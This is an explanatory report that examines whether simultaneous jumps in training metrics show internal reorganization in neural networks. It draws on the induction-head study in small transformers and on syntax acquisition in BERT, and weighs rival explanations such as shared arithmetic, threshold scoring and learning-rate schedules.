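# Simultaneous jumps in training metrics as evidence of internal reorganization in neural networks

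## What it means for training metrics to jump together

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training program measures the error in the outputs and shifts the weights in a direction that should reduce it. The size of each shift depends on a setting called the learning rate, which engineers usually raise and lower on a schedule during training.

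Researchers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training to track how the network changes. A metric is any number that one can compute from a checkpoint. Most metrics change gradually over a training run, but some change sharply within a small part of it, and sometimes several do so at nearly the same moment. Researchers have interpreted these joint jumps as a sign of a single structural change inside the network. This interpretation is appealing because metrics are easy to track, while analyzing a network's structure is slow work. But several metrics can also change at once for other reasons.

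The onset of a jump is the point at which a metric starts to change sharply, as defined by a stated rule. One simple rule is to use the first checkpoint at which the metric has covered a tenth of the distance from its starting value to its final value. A coincidence occurs when the onsets of two or more metrics fall within the same short window of training, whatever the cause. Researchers can check whether a coincidence recurs by repeating the run and changing only the seed, the random starting condition.

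### What the metrics measure

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every possible next token. The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token at one position in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked this loss for the name "The Dursleys" in a passage from Harry Potter, where the last of the name's four tokens is "leys". The loss on "leys" is 1.39 if the model gives it a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

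The loss that engineers usually plot is an average over individual tokens in many texts, so it can hide a jump. If the loss on one token in a thousand suddenly falls from 1.39 to 0.11, the average falls by only about 0.0013.

A probe is a simple predictor, often a logistic regression, that tests whether some piece of information can be read from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. A researcher might train one to name each word's part of speech from the third layer's activations, and record its accuracy at every checkpoint. High accuracy means that the information is present in a readable form, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, that a probe trained at one checkpoint degrades at another because the network's internal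 coordinates shift during training. A sudden fall in a fixed probe's accuracy may therefore mean only that the information has moved.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. For each position in a text, a head divides a total weight of one among that position and the earlier ones, and carries information forward from each in proportion to its weight. Statistics of these weights can serve as metrics. For example, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, computed a previous-token score for each head, which is high when the head gives a lot of weight to the token just before the current one.

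An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the current token is the second "cat". The head attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and raises its probability as the next token. This requires two heads in different layers. The first stores at each position which token came before it, and the second, the induction head, uses this information to find "sat". Since the rule works for any tokens, Olsson and colleagues tested for it on repeated random sequences. Their prefix-matching score is high when a head attends to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

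The last kind of metric measures the network's behaviour as a whole. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on the same 512 sequences and joined its 16 predictions for each into one vector of 8,192 numbers, called the functional output. This vector is a point that moves during training, and a sharp turn or an unusually fast stretch in its path counts as a jump.

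### When the scoring makes the jump

Interest in sudden change grew with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Many tests use exact match, which gives one point for a wholly correct answer and nothing otherwise. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it scores a point with probability p⁵.

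| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on five tokens | Expected wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The first column rises evenly and the last one falls evenly, but exact match climbs from 0.03 to 0.59, with nearly half of the gain in the final step. A small test can make the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.03 will get none of 20 questions right slightly more than half the time, and so appear to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors within one answer are not really independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

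"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden. On arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 family seemed to rise suddenly with model size. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or a multiple-choice score, both of which jump at a threshold. The paper concludes that some published cases were products of the analysis, but does not rule out that some abilities emerge suddenly.

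The original argument was about model size, but it assumes only that per-token accuracy rises smoothly, so it also applies to a training run. The same arithmetic can make unrelated tasks appear to jump together. If a general improvement raises per-token accuracy on two unrelated tasks with five-token answers, accuracy on whole answers will seem to take off late in the rise for both.

Researchers responded by using continuous metrics such as per-token loss, which give credit for partial improvement. Sharp changes still appeared in some cases. Barez and colleagues cite sharp transitions within single training runs in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and internal representations, and they conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. However, a continuous metric can still make gradual improvement look sudden. For example, exact match averaged over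 enough questions is a continuous but steep function of per-token accuracy.

Researchers next tracked several metrics at once, reasoning that a distortion in one formula should not appear in the others at the same time. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare character by character. They sampled text at each checkpoint, counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text, and averaged the results over five seeds. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. In the same part of training, the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and two statistics of how evenly the words were spread also changed sharply. Hong and Hong took this agreement as evidence of a genuine reorganization.

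These metrics all describe the same generated words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Two of them are variance-to-mean ratios, one for the number of correct words in a 21-word window and the other for the number of incorrect words. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the number of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so its ratio is 1 − p. The ratio for incorrect words is p. As the model improves, the first ratio must therefore fall from near 1 while the second rises towards 1, which is the "flip" that Hong and Hong report. A sudden rise in p would still need explaining, but the two ratios are not independent evidence of it. Word length and vocabulary depend less closely on p.

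### The argument from coincidence

When events that rarely coincide happen together, it is reasonable to look for a common cause. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this reasoning in a 1956 book. In one of his examples, quoted by Hofer-Szabó in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, both lamps in a room go out at once. Two bulbs rarely burn out at the same moment, so one looks for a blown fuse. Olsson and colleagues reasoned in this way about induction heads, which formed just as their models became better at using long contexts.

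The argument is easier to examine as a comparison of likelihoods. Let J be the joint jump, S the hypothesis that one structural change produced it, and R some rival hypothesis. The strength of the case for S over R depends on the ratio

P(J | S) / P(J | R),

the probability of the joint jump if S is true, divided by its probability if R is true. Under the philosopher Ian Hacking's Law of Likelihood, which *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) restates, data support S over R whenever the ratio exceeds 1. Hacking later objected that the ratio does not measure the strength of evidence on one scale across applications, so a ratio of 10 in one study need not mean the same as a ratio of 10 in another.

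For a joint jump in training there are four main rivals:

- The metrics share arithmetic, so that a change in one underlying quantity moves all of them by calculation.
- Many metrics change during a crowded period of training, and some of the onsets fall together by chance.
- An outside driver, such as a change in the learning rate, speeds up or slows down many separate processes in the network at once.
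- Several linked changes, each of which prepares the next, follow one another too closely for the checkpoints to separate them.

The ratio can vary greatly between rival explanations. If the onsets are few and the run is long, a chance coincidence is improbable and the ratio is large. If the metrics' calculations overlap so much that they would jump together anyway, P(J | R) is close to 1, and the coincidence is not evidence of reorganization, however exact it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes a similar case in which a dart lands on a board with one marked region inside another. Every hit on the inner region is also a hit on the outer one, so no further cause is needed to explain why the two occur together.

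It is harder to rule out that a jump consists of several linked changes. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500. The previous-token scores of the first-layer heads rose from about that step on, and the prefix-matching scores of the induction heads rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Someone with a checkpoint only every 20,000 steps would have seen a single jump. Whether a circuit that forms in stages counts as one change or several is partly a matter of definition, but a claim that everything changed at a single moment needs checkpoints close enough together to show it.

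Even a large ratio can point to the wrong cause. In another of Reichenbach's examples, the two leading actors of a theatre troupe often fall ill on the same evening because they eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad on one evening in ten. Both actors fall ill with probability 0.64 when it is bad and 0.01 when it is not, so a double illness is 64 times as likely with bad food. But the prior odds of bad food were only 1 to 9, so its probability after a double illness is 0.88, and on about one such evening in eight the food was fine. A single training run is like a single evening. A pattern that recurs over many seeds is better evidence of some connection, but it does not show which one, since a scheduled change in the learning rate also comes at the same step in every run.

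In Reichenbach's terms, the structural change that researchers infer from the jumps would itself be a common cause of them. For training metrics, it is clearer to use "common cause" only for other factors that move several metrics.

### Reorganization and growth

Even if all four rival explanations fail and something inside the network did change, a mechanism that was already at work may simply have grown stronger. That would not be a reorganization, which is a change in which internal mechanism produces the network's outputs. Steady growth in an existing mechanism can look abrupt. For example, when an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, the standard formula gives the first token a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first token's score minus the second's. If d climbs steadily from −4 to 4, the weight rises from 0.02 to 0.98, and about four fifths of that rise happens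 in the middle half of the climb. Any metric that depends on this head will tend to change sharply in the same period, although no mechanism has replaced another.

Carroll and colleagues provide a clearer case of one mechanism replacing another. They trained transformers to infer hidden rules from examples, with the rules drawn from a fixed list. A model could predict well by fitting a rule to the examples with ridge regression, a general method that also works for rules outside the list, or by averaging the listed rules according to how well each fit the examples. With lists of intermediate length, the models first came close to ridge regression and then moved towards averaging the listed rules. Their error on rules outside the list fell and later rose, which is hard to explain if training only strengthened a single mechanism. However, the evidence comes from the models' outputs and estimates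 of their complexity, not from tracing the computation inside them.

Growth and reorganization can also occur together, at different speeds. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early and begins to answer new ones correctly only much later. Researchers who analyzed the internals of networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) found that a general mechanism, one that also works on new examples, grew gradually while memorization still dominated the outputs. Accuracy on new examples jumped once the general mechanism became dominant and the memorizing parts disappeared. Barez and colleagues use this case to explain why they speak of phase transitions without assuming that behaviour and internal mechanisms change at the same time, or that either changes abruptly. They also cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads acquired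 induction-like behaviour gradually and only their combined effect changed abruptly.

This affects the numerator of the likelihood ratio, P(J | S), as well as the denominator. In a network that groks, a metric of the general mechanism can begin to rise long before accuracy on new examples does, even though a single reorganization causes both increases. We therefore can't assume that P(J | S) is 1, and it may be quite low when one metric is internal and the other behavioural.

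## The induction head transition in language models

The best-known argument from a joint jump is about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it in March 2022. Their group had already worked out how induction heads operate in two-layer transformers, and had found none in one-layer transformers. Chris Olah, a member of the group, then noticed a small bump in the training loss of a two-layer model. He looked at what changed most in the per-token losses across the bump, and connected that change with in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The group then tracked this change in 34 models. They proposed that induction heads form at the bump and drive the other changes there, and that these heads might account for most in-context learning even in large models.

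The group became interested in in-context learning because it changed at the bump, so it is less surprising that these two metrics changed together in the first model. That agreement is how the group found the effect, and the tests of it came from other models and other metrics.

### The models and the measurements

Twelve of the models were small transformers with one to six layers. Six of these had only attention layers, and the other six also had MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. The group trained the same twelve designs again on a second dataset. Six larger models had 4 to 40 layers and between 13 million and 13 billion weights. The last four belonged to an experiment with a modified architecture. Each model was trained once, so there are no repeats with different seeds.

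The small models trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, and the group saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. For the larger models, they saved one each time the number of steps doubled, which gave only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model.

Olsson and colleagues followed four metrics:

- The in-context learning score is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. It is positive if the model predicts better when it has more text to draw on.
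- The prefix-matching score of each attention head comes from a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times.
- The loss curve shows the average loss on 10,000 tokens, one from each of 10,000 texts.
- The per-token loss vector lists the losses on these 10,000 tokens separately. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, turns each vector into a point on a two-dimensional plot. The points from one model's checkpoints form a path.

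Only the prefix-matching score looks inside the network. The other three all come from losses on individual tokens, so they are not fully independent.

### What changed in the window

All four metrics changed early in training in the models with two or more layers, and none of them did in the one-layer models.

| Metric | Two or more layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning score | Rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats | Stays low |
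| Prefix-matching scores | Rise abruptly in some heads | Stay low |
| Loss curve | Has a bump | Has no bump |
| Path of per-token losses | Turns abruptly | Does not turn abruptly |

A nat is the unit of loss when loss is computed with the natural logarithm. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Before the change, the factor was less than 1.2.

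The bump was the only stretch of the loss curve where the loss fell faster for a while instead of levelling off. The loss is averaged over all tokens, so a change in only a few would barely show, but copying can help predict a large share of ordinary text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context.

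Olsson and colleagues placed the changes at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models. Their technical notes give a range of about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. They chose the window highlighted in their plots based on how fast the in-context learning score was changing, then marked the same window on the plots of the other metrics. The window therefore matches the score by construction, and readers have to judge by eye whether the other metrics changed inside it. They did not calculate a separate onset for each metric, although the small models had enough checkpoints for this, with about 40 in a range of 2 billion tokens.

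The 50th and 500th tokens were arbitrary choices, but that doesn't seem to explain the jump. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, while after the window it kept improving well beyond that point. The group also compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier tokens, and again found that the larger models' scores differed only slightly.

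A more serious weakness is that the score is a difference between two losses, so it doesn't change when both fall by the same amount. It stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes. But if the loss on the 50th token falls from 3.5 to 3.0 and the loss on the 500th falls from 3.1 to 2.6, the score is 0.4 both times, even though the model has improved at both positions and may be using new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this, and considered it safer to attribute most in-context learning to induction heads at the transition than at the end of training.

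The score also doesn't directly measure what many researchers call in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*) found that accuracy on such tasks depends mainly on another kind of head, so a jump in the score need not mean a jump in this ability.

### The one-layer comparison

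The one-layer models provide stronger evidence than the coincidence alone because they show what happens when the proposed cause cannot occur. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model cannot form one. If induction heads cause the other changes, one-layer models should not show those changes either, and they did not.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model would have to be very large to complete repeated sequences by any method. They measured size as the product of the number of heads, the length of the vectors that represent tokens, and the number of bits of precision. With one layer, this product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with two layers it only needs to grow with the logarithm of the length.

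The proof divides the input between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice knows which token followed each earlier position, and Bob knows which position matters. In a one-layer model, each head adds up contributions from all positions, so Alice can add up her share and send Bob one short summary per head. Bob can then compute the model's answer. But Alice doesn't know which token Bob needs, so her summaries must contain enough information to recover any of her tokens, which is impossible if the text is long and the model is small.

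This theorem does not prove that the actual one-layer models were too small for the task. They had 12 heads and vectors of length 768, and the product of these, 9,216, exceeds their context length of 8,192 tokens even before it is multiplied by the bits of precision. The theorem's bound also includes an unspecified constant. The theorem explains why a single layer must be large to do the task, but the evidence that these models did not learn it comes from the measurements.

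The likelihood ratio shows which rival explanations the comparison weakens. Let J be the joint jump in the deeper models and N its absence in the one-layer models. If S is the hypothesis that induction heads caused the jump and R is a rival, then

P(J and N | S) / P(J and N | R) = [P(J | S) / P(J | R)] × [P(N | J, S) / P(N | J, R)].

The first factor is the evidence from the coincidence, and the second is the evidence added by the one-layer models. Under S, N is close to certain. Suppose R is an outside driver, such as a change in the learning rate or an unusual stretch of training data. The small one-layer models were trained on the same data, in the same order and with the same schedule, as the deeper ones, so the driver should have affected them too. P(N | J, R) is then small and the second factor is large, unless the driver somehow affects only deeper networks.

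Olsson and colleagues were more cautious, calling the comparison "pretty weak evidence by itself" because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. The second factor is close to 1 for any rival explanation that also requires two layers.

### What happened to individual tokens

To see what the models had learned, the group compared per-token losses on the opening of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the passage. For example, the loss on "leys" in "The Dursleys" fell sharply. The name appears repeatedly, so a model that copies from earlier text can complete it.

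The loss on another token rose. The passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter". After the transition, the models predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs" again, and gave less probability to the correct continuation.

The rise in loss is more informative than the fall, because a model that was only getting better at predicting text would tend to improve on both tokens. Learning to copy would improve predictions where the text repeats itself and worsen them where a familiar word has a new continuation. The same pattern appeared in the rest of the passage, and the change was similar across models.

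Olsson and colleagues described the example as an anecdote from a single passage, meant to give an intuition rather than systematic evidence. It shows only that the models' behaviour shifted toward copying. Any copying mechanism would have the same effect on these two tokens, whether or not it consists of induction heads.

### Checks for outside causes

Olsson and colleagues looked for scheduled changes in training that might have caused the jump, and reported that none seemed to match the window. According to their technical notes, however, the learning rate for the small models rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the end of this warm-up overlapped with the range of 1 to 3 billion tokens in which these models changed. This overlap weakens the check, but the increase was steady, and the one-layer models went through the warm-up without a jump.

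The notes also describe an effect of the training schedule. At step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, the group reduced the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. At exactly this step, the loss curves of all the small models deviated slightly, as did a measure of prefix matching calculated directly from the weights of the attention heads. These deviations had nothing to do with induction heads forming. The reduction came after the main transition in the small models, so it does not explain that transition, but it shows that a scheduled change can move a behavioural metric and an internal one at once.

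The small models were originally trained on a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources. As a check on the training data, the group trained the same designs on a second dataset, which contained only books from the internet. The transition developed in the same way, so it did not depend on one particular stretch of the original data.

Within each dataset, however, every model saw the same tokens in the same order, so the similar timing in so many models is weaker evidence than if each had trained on its own sample of text. We would also expect similar settings to produce similar timing, since Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could predict when induction heads form from the batch size and context length, regardless of model size.

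The larger models had too few checkpoints to show whether the metrics changed together. In the four smallest of these six models, the checkpoints around the window fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside it. If induction heads had formed at 2.3 billion tokens and the in-context learning score had risen at 4 billion, both changes would have first appeared at the same checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues made the more general point that a coincidence among 15 points in time is less surprising.

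### A shared cause inside the network

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads and better in-context learning might both result from some other change inside the network, which they called a shared latent variable. They gave the example that models might learn at this point to compose layers, meaning that a later layer begins to use what an earlier one has written into the activations. Induction heads depend on this ability, but other mechanisms could too. If several of them formed at the same time, induction heads might be responsible for only part of the improvement in in-context learning.

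This objection is hard to answer with timing evidence. If learning to compose layers makes many mechanisms possible, we would expect induction heads to form, the in-context learning score to rise, the loss to fall faster and the path of per-token losses to turn, all within a short period. We would also expect none of these changes in one-layer models, which have no layers to compose. Both factors of the likelihood ratio are therefore close to 1. More checkpoints or more models of the same kind would not help much, because both hypotheses predict the same results.

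The Harry Potter example helps a little, since it shows that much of the change looked like copying. But the score averages over all kinds of text, and mechanisms other than copying could have contributed to it.

The objection matters most for large models, which have more attention heads and so more room for mechanisms that small models have no room for. Olsson and colleagues thought that, above some size, these could together contribute more to the transition than induction heads do. Şahin and colleagues later found some support for separating induction heads from the other mechanisms. When they trained a billion-parameter model with most of the pressure to copy removed, the usual jump disappeared, but the model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy from the prompt, at about the usual time.

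Even if the objection is right, something changed inside the network, because learning to compose layers would itself be a structural change, and possibly a reorganization. The coincidence and the one-layer comparison are therefore better evidence that an internal change took place than that induction heads caused all of its effects. Olsson and colleagues rated the co-occurrence evidence as "medium" and correlational for models of every size.

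"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) provides stronger evidence from two interventions. The first modified the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form induction heads. The transition then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer ones. The second removed attention heads one at a time from small models, and showed that almost all in-context learning in the attention-only models came from induction heads. The second experiment did not include the larger models.

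## Syntax acquisition in BERT: two onsets inside one drop in loss

In the induction head study, readers had to judge by eye whether the metrics changed together. A later paper, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), used a formal rule to date each change in BERT, a different kind of language model. It found two changes, one after the other, within a single steep drop in loss early in training. Some attention heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences at the start of the drop, and the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones later in the same drop.

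BERT is a transformer that learns to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. In training, 15% of the tokens are hidden, and the loss counts only those. Chen and colleagues trained the standard 12-layer version, BERT-base, on Wikipedia and books with three random seeds. They analyzed only the first 300,000 steps because some runs later became numerically unstable.

### Syntax in the attention and in the outputs

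A dependency parse is a common way to describe the structure of a sentence. It links each word except the main one to a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Each link has a label, such as adjective or direct object. Earlier research had found that some of BERT's heads specialize in one kind of link. For example, one head connects adjectives to nouns and another connects objects to verbs. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

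They measured it with a probe that needs no training of its own. For each word, the probe takes one attention head and predicts that the word's parent is the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. For each kind of link, the probe uses the head with the most accurate predictions. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all words whose parent the probe predicts correctly, here on 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents with known parses. The score is "unlabeled" because the probe has to predict only the parent, not the kind of link.

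The group measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ only slightly, and only one is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT does not directly assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the group hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens. The model scores a point if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

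UAS is calculated from attention weights on newspaper text, and BLiMP accuracy is calculated from output probabilities on short constructed sentences, so the two scores have no calculation in common. However, BLiMP accuracy and the loss both depend on how well the model predicts masked tokens.

### A rule for locating a break

Chen and colleagues date a change by the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. For a metric f and a chosen distance Δ, the rule is

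break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ. Their difference is large where slow growth turns into fast growth. For a metric that falls, such as the loss, the sign has to be reversed. The example below uses invented scores and Δ = 5,000.

| Step | Parse score | Bend | Grammar score | Bend |
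|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.20 | | 0.55 | |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 15,000 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 25,000 | 0.45 | −0.16 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| 35,000 | 0.51 | | 0.70 | |

The parse score gains 0.02 just before step 20,000 and 0.21 just after it, so its bend there is 0.19, the largest in the column. The largest bend in the grammar score is at step 25,000. The rule therefore gives two onsets, 5,000 steps apart.

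With Δ = 10,000, the bend in the grammar score is 0.02 at step 15,000, 0.09 at step 20,000 and 0.08 at step 25,000, so its onset moves to step 20,000, the same as the parse score's. The simpler rule from the start of this report, which takes the first checkpoint at which a metric has covered a tenth of its total change, also puts both onsets at step 20,000. Whether two metrics jump together or in sequence can thus depend on the rule used to find the onsets, so a study that reports simultaneous jumps should show that they remain simultaneous under other reasonable rules.

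The break rule also reacts to noise, since a random dip followed by a recovery looks like a bend. It also returns a point even for a curve with no real break. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, instead used the first checkpoint where a metric passes a fixed threshold, to reduce sensitivity to small fluctuations.

### The two onsets

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply over a stretch spanning 20,000 to 30,000 steps. UAS rose sharply as this drop began, which Chen and colleagues call the structure onset. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, by Saphra, who co-wrote the study, places this onset about 20,000 steps into training. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Later in the same drop, BLiMP accuracy suddenly began to rise, which the group calls the capabilities onset.

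A plot of the loss alone would have shown one event. Much of the drop came after UAS had stopped rising, but someone who compared only the loss and UAS might still have attributed all of it to the new attention structure.

Another metric suggests that the gap between the onsets was not just an error in dating them. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. Chen and colleagues estimated it for the vectors with which BERT represents whole texts. Their method compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly through d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first for a fraction x⁻ᵈ of the points. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away for half of the points in one dimension, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.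 The method estimates d from the observed ratios of the two distances.

The intrinsic dimension fell during most of training, including just before the structure onset. Between the two onsets it rose abruptly, and then it started to fall again. The squared size of the loss gradient, the group's other measure of complexity, also rose sharply and then stopped rising at the capabilities onset. Chen and colleagues interpret this stretch as a phase of rapid memorization. The data show that the network was changing in a distinctive way between the onsets, but they do not establish that it was memorizing information.

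Results on individual BLiMP tests are also evidence against a general improvement that lifted every score. Accuracy on most tests rose clearly at the capabilities onset, but on some of them it fell at the structure onset. The rise in loss on "Mrs Potter" in the induction head study is similar evidence.

The order of the onsets is some evidence that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but it does not establish this. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra argues that if a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together. A structure that appeared only after the function could not have caused it, so the opposite order would have ruled out the attention structure as a cause. But the structure would also come first in every seed if the two developed independently and the structure were easier to learn.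 Three runs with the same order show only that the order is stable.

### Checks with continuous scores

Both UAS and BLiMP accuracy depend on thresholds, so the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues applies to them. A word counts as correct in UAS only if its parent receives the most attention. If the weight on the parent grows from 0.28 to 0.32 while the strongest competitor stays at 0.30, the word goes from wrong to right, although the attention has hardly changed. A BLiMP pair also becomes correct as soon as the acceptable sentence is slightly more probable than the other one. If many words or pairs crossed their thresholds at about the same time, gradual changes would look like a jump.

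Chen and colleagues therefore replotted both results without thresholds. They replaced UAS with the attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + q), where p is the probability of the acceptable sentence in a pair and q that of the unacceptable one. On either score, a rise from 0.28 to 0.32 counts only as a rise of 0.04. The breaks remained clear in both, so scoring answers as right or wrong did not create them. They also remained when the group plotted training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps.

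The new scores can still turn steady change into a steep curve. The ratio p/(p + q) equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is now the difference between the two log probabilities, so it follows the same S-shaped curve as the weights of a head that divides its attention between two tokens.

Choosing the best head can also create a bend in the score. Suppose one head finds the parent for 30% of adjectives throughout training, while another improves steadily from 0% to 80%. The score for adjectives stays at 30% until the second head overtakes the first, and then begins to rise. The continuous version also uses maximum attention weights, so it does not fully remove this effect. But the second head improves steadily here, so the score only bends. A spike as short as the one in BERT would require the best heads to improve quickly.

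### The comparison across 25 seeds

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either loss or BLiMP accuracy among the fully trained MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT-base models that differ only in seed. If syntactic attention structure produces grammatical ability, one might expect models with more of that structure to be better at grammar.

The paper reports R² values of −2821 and −317 for these comparisons. R² is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. An ordinary fitted line can't do worse than the mean on the points used to fit it, so its R² can't be negative. These figures therefore don't measure the strength of a correlation in the usual way. The null result rests on the plots, which don't even show a clear pattern, according to Saphra.

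One explanation, which Saphra also offers, is that the seeds differ too little in UAS for any effect on behaviour to be visible. An invented example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that every extra 0.1 of UAS adds 0.02 to grammar accuracy. If the seeds' UAS values have a standard deviation of 0.01, this effect contributes a standard deviation of only 0.002 to accuracy. If other differences between the seeds contribute 0.01, the correlation is

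0.002 / √(0.002² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.20.

With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. A study of this size would detect the effect only about 15% of the time.

Another possibility is that a model needs some of the structure to learn grammar but gains nothing from having more. The null result would then be expected, since all 25 models would have enough. Aoyama and Wilcox similarly conclude that the strength of the attention patterns does not explain how good a model's grammar eventually becomes. The structure could also have helped during learning and stopped mattering by the end. Comparing finished models cannot distinguish these possibilities from the simpler one that the structure never mattered.

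Changing the structure during training provides a more direct test. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalized attention between syntactically linked words. UAS then never spiked, and BLiMP accuracy after 100,000 steps was 0.67, compared with 0.74 in ordinary training. By 300,000 steps the gap had widened, with accuracies of 0.62 and 0.75. When they rewarded such attention instead, both onsets came earlier, but accuracy at 100,000 steps was again 0.74, which fits the idea that extra structure brings no extra benefit. Whenever they moved the structure onset, the capabilities onset moved with it, which one would not expect if the two processes merely ran at different speeds.

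The group acknowledges that the penalty may also have affected something closely related to the structure. Grammar accuracy stayed well above 0.5 without the spike, so the structure cannot be the only source of grammatical ability. The penalized models also had an early drop in loss, at around step 6,000, which the group attributes to a different strategy that relies on more distant words. A sharp fall in loss therefore does not by itself show that syntactic attention structure has formed.

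### What sparse checkpoints and averages can hide

Another set of metrics in the same study also appeared to jump together, though the group was less sure of the timing. They hid one token in each of many short segments of text and measured the probability the model gave to that token. Longer segments gave the model more surrounding tokens to use. In ordinary training, predictions improved abruptly for every segment length at the structure onset, but in the penalized models they improved first for the longest segments and then for progressively shorter ones.

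The spacing of checkpoints may explain why ordinary training appears to bring one large change and penalized training many small ones. The changes in the penalized models began much earlier, when the group was saving checkpoints more often than it did around the structure onset. Chen and colleagues say that the ordinary models may have gone through a similar sequence too quickly for them to see it.

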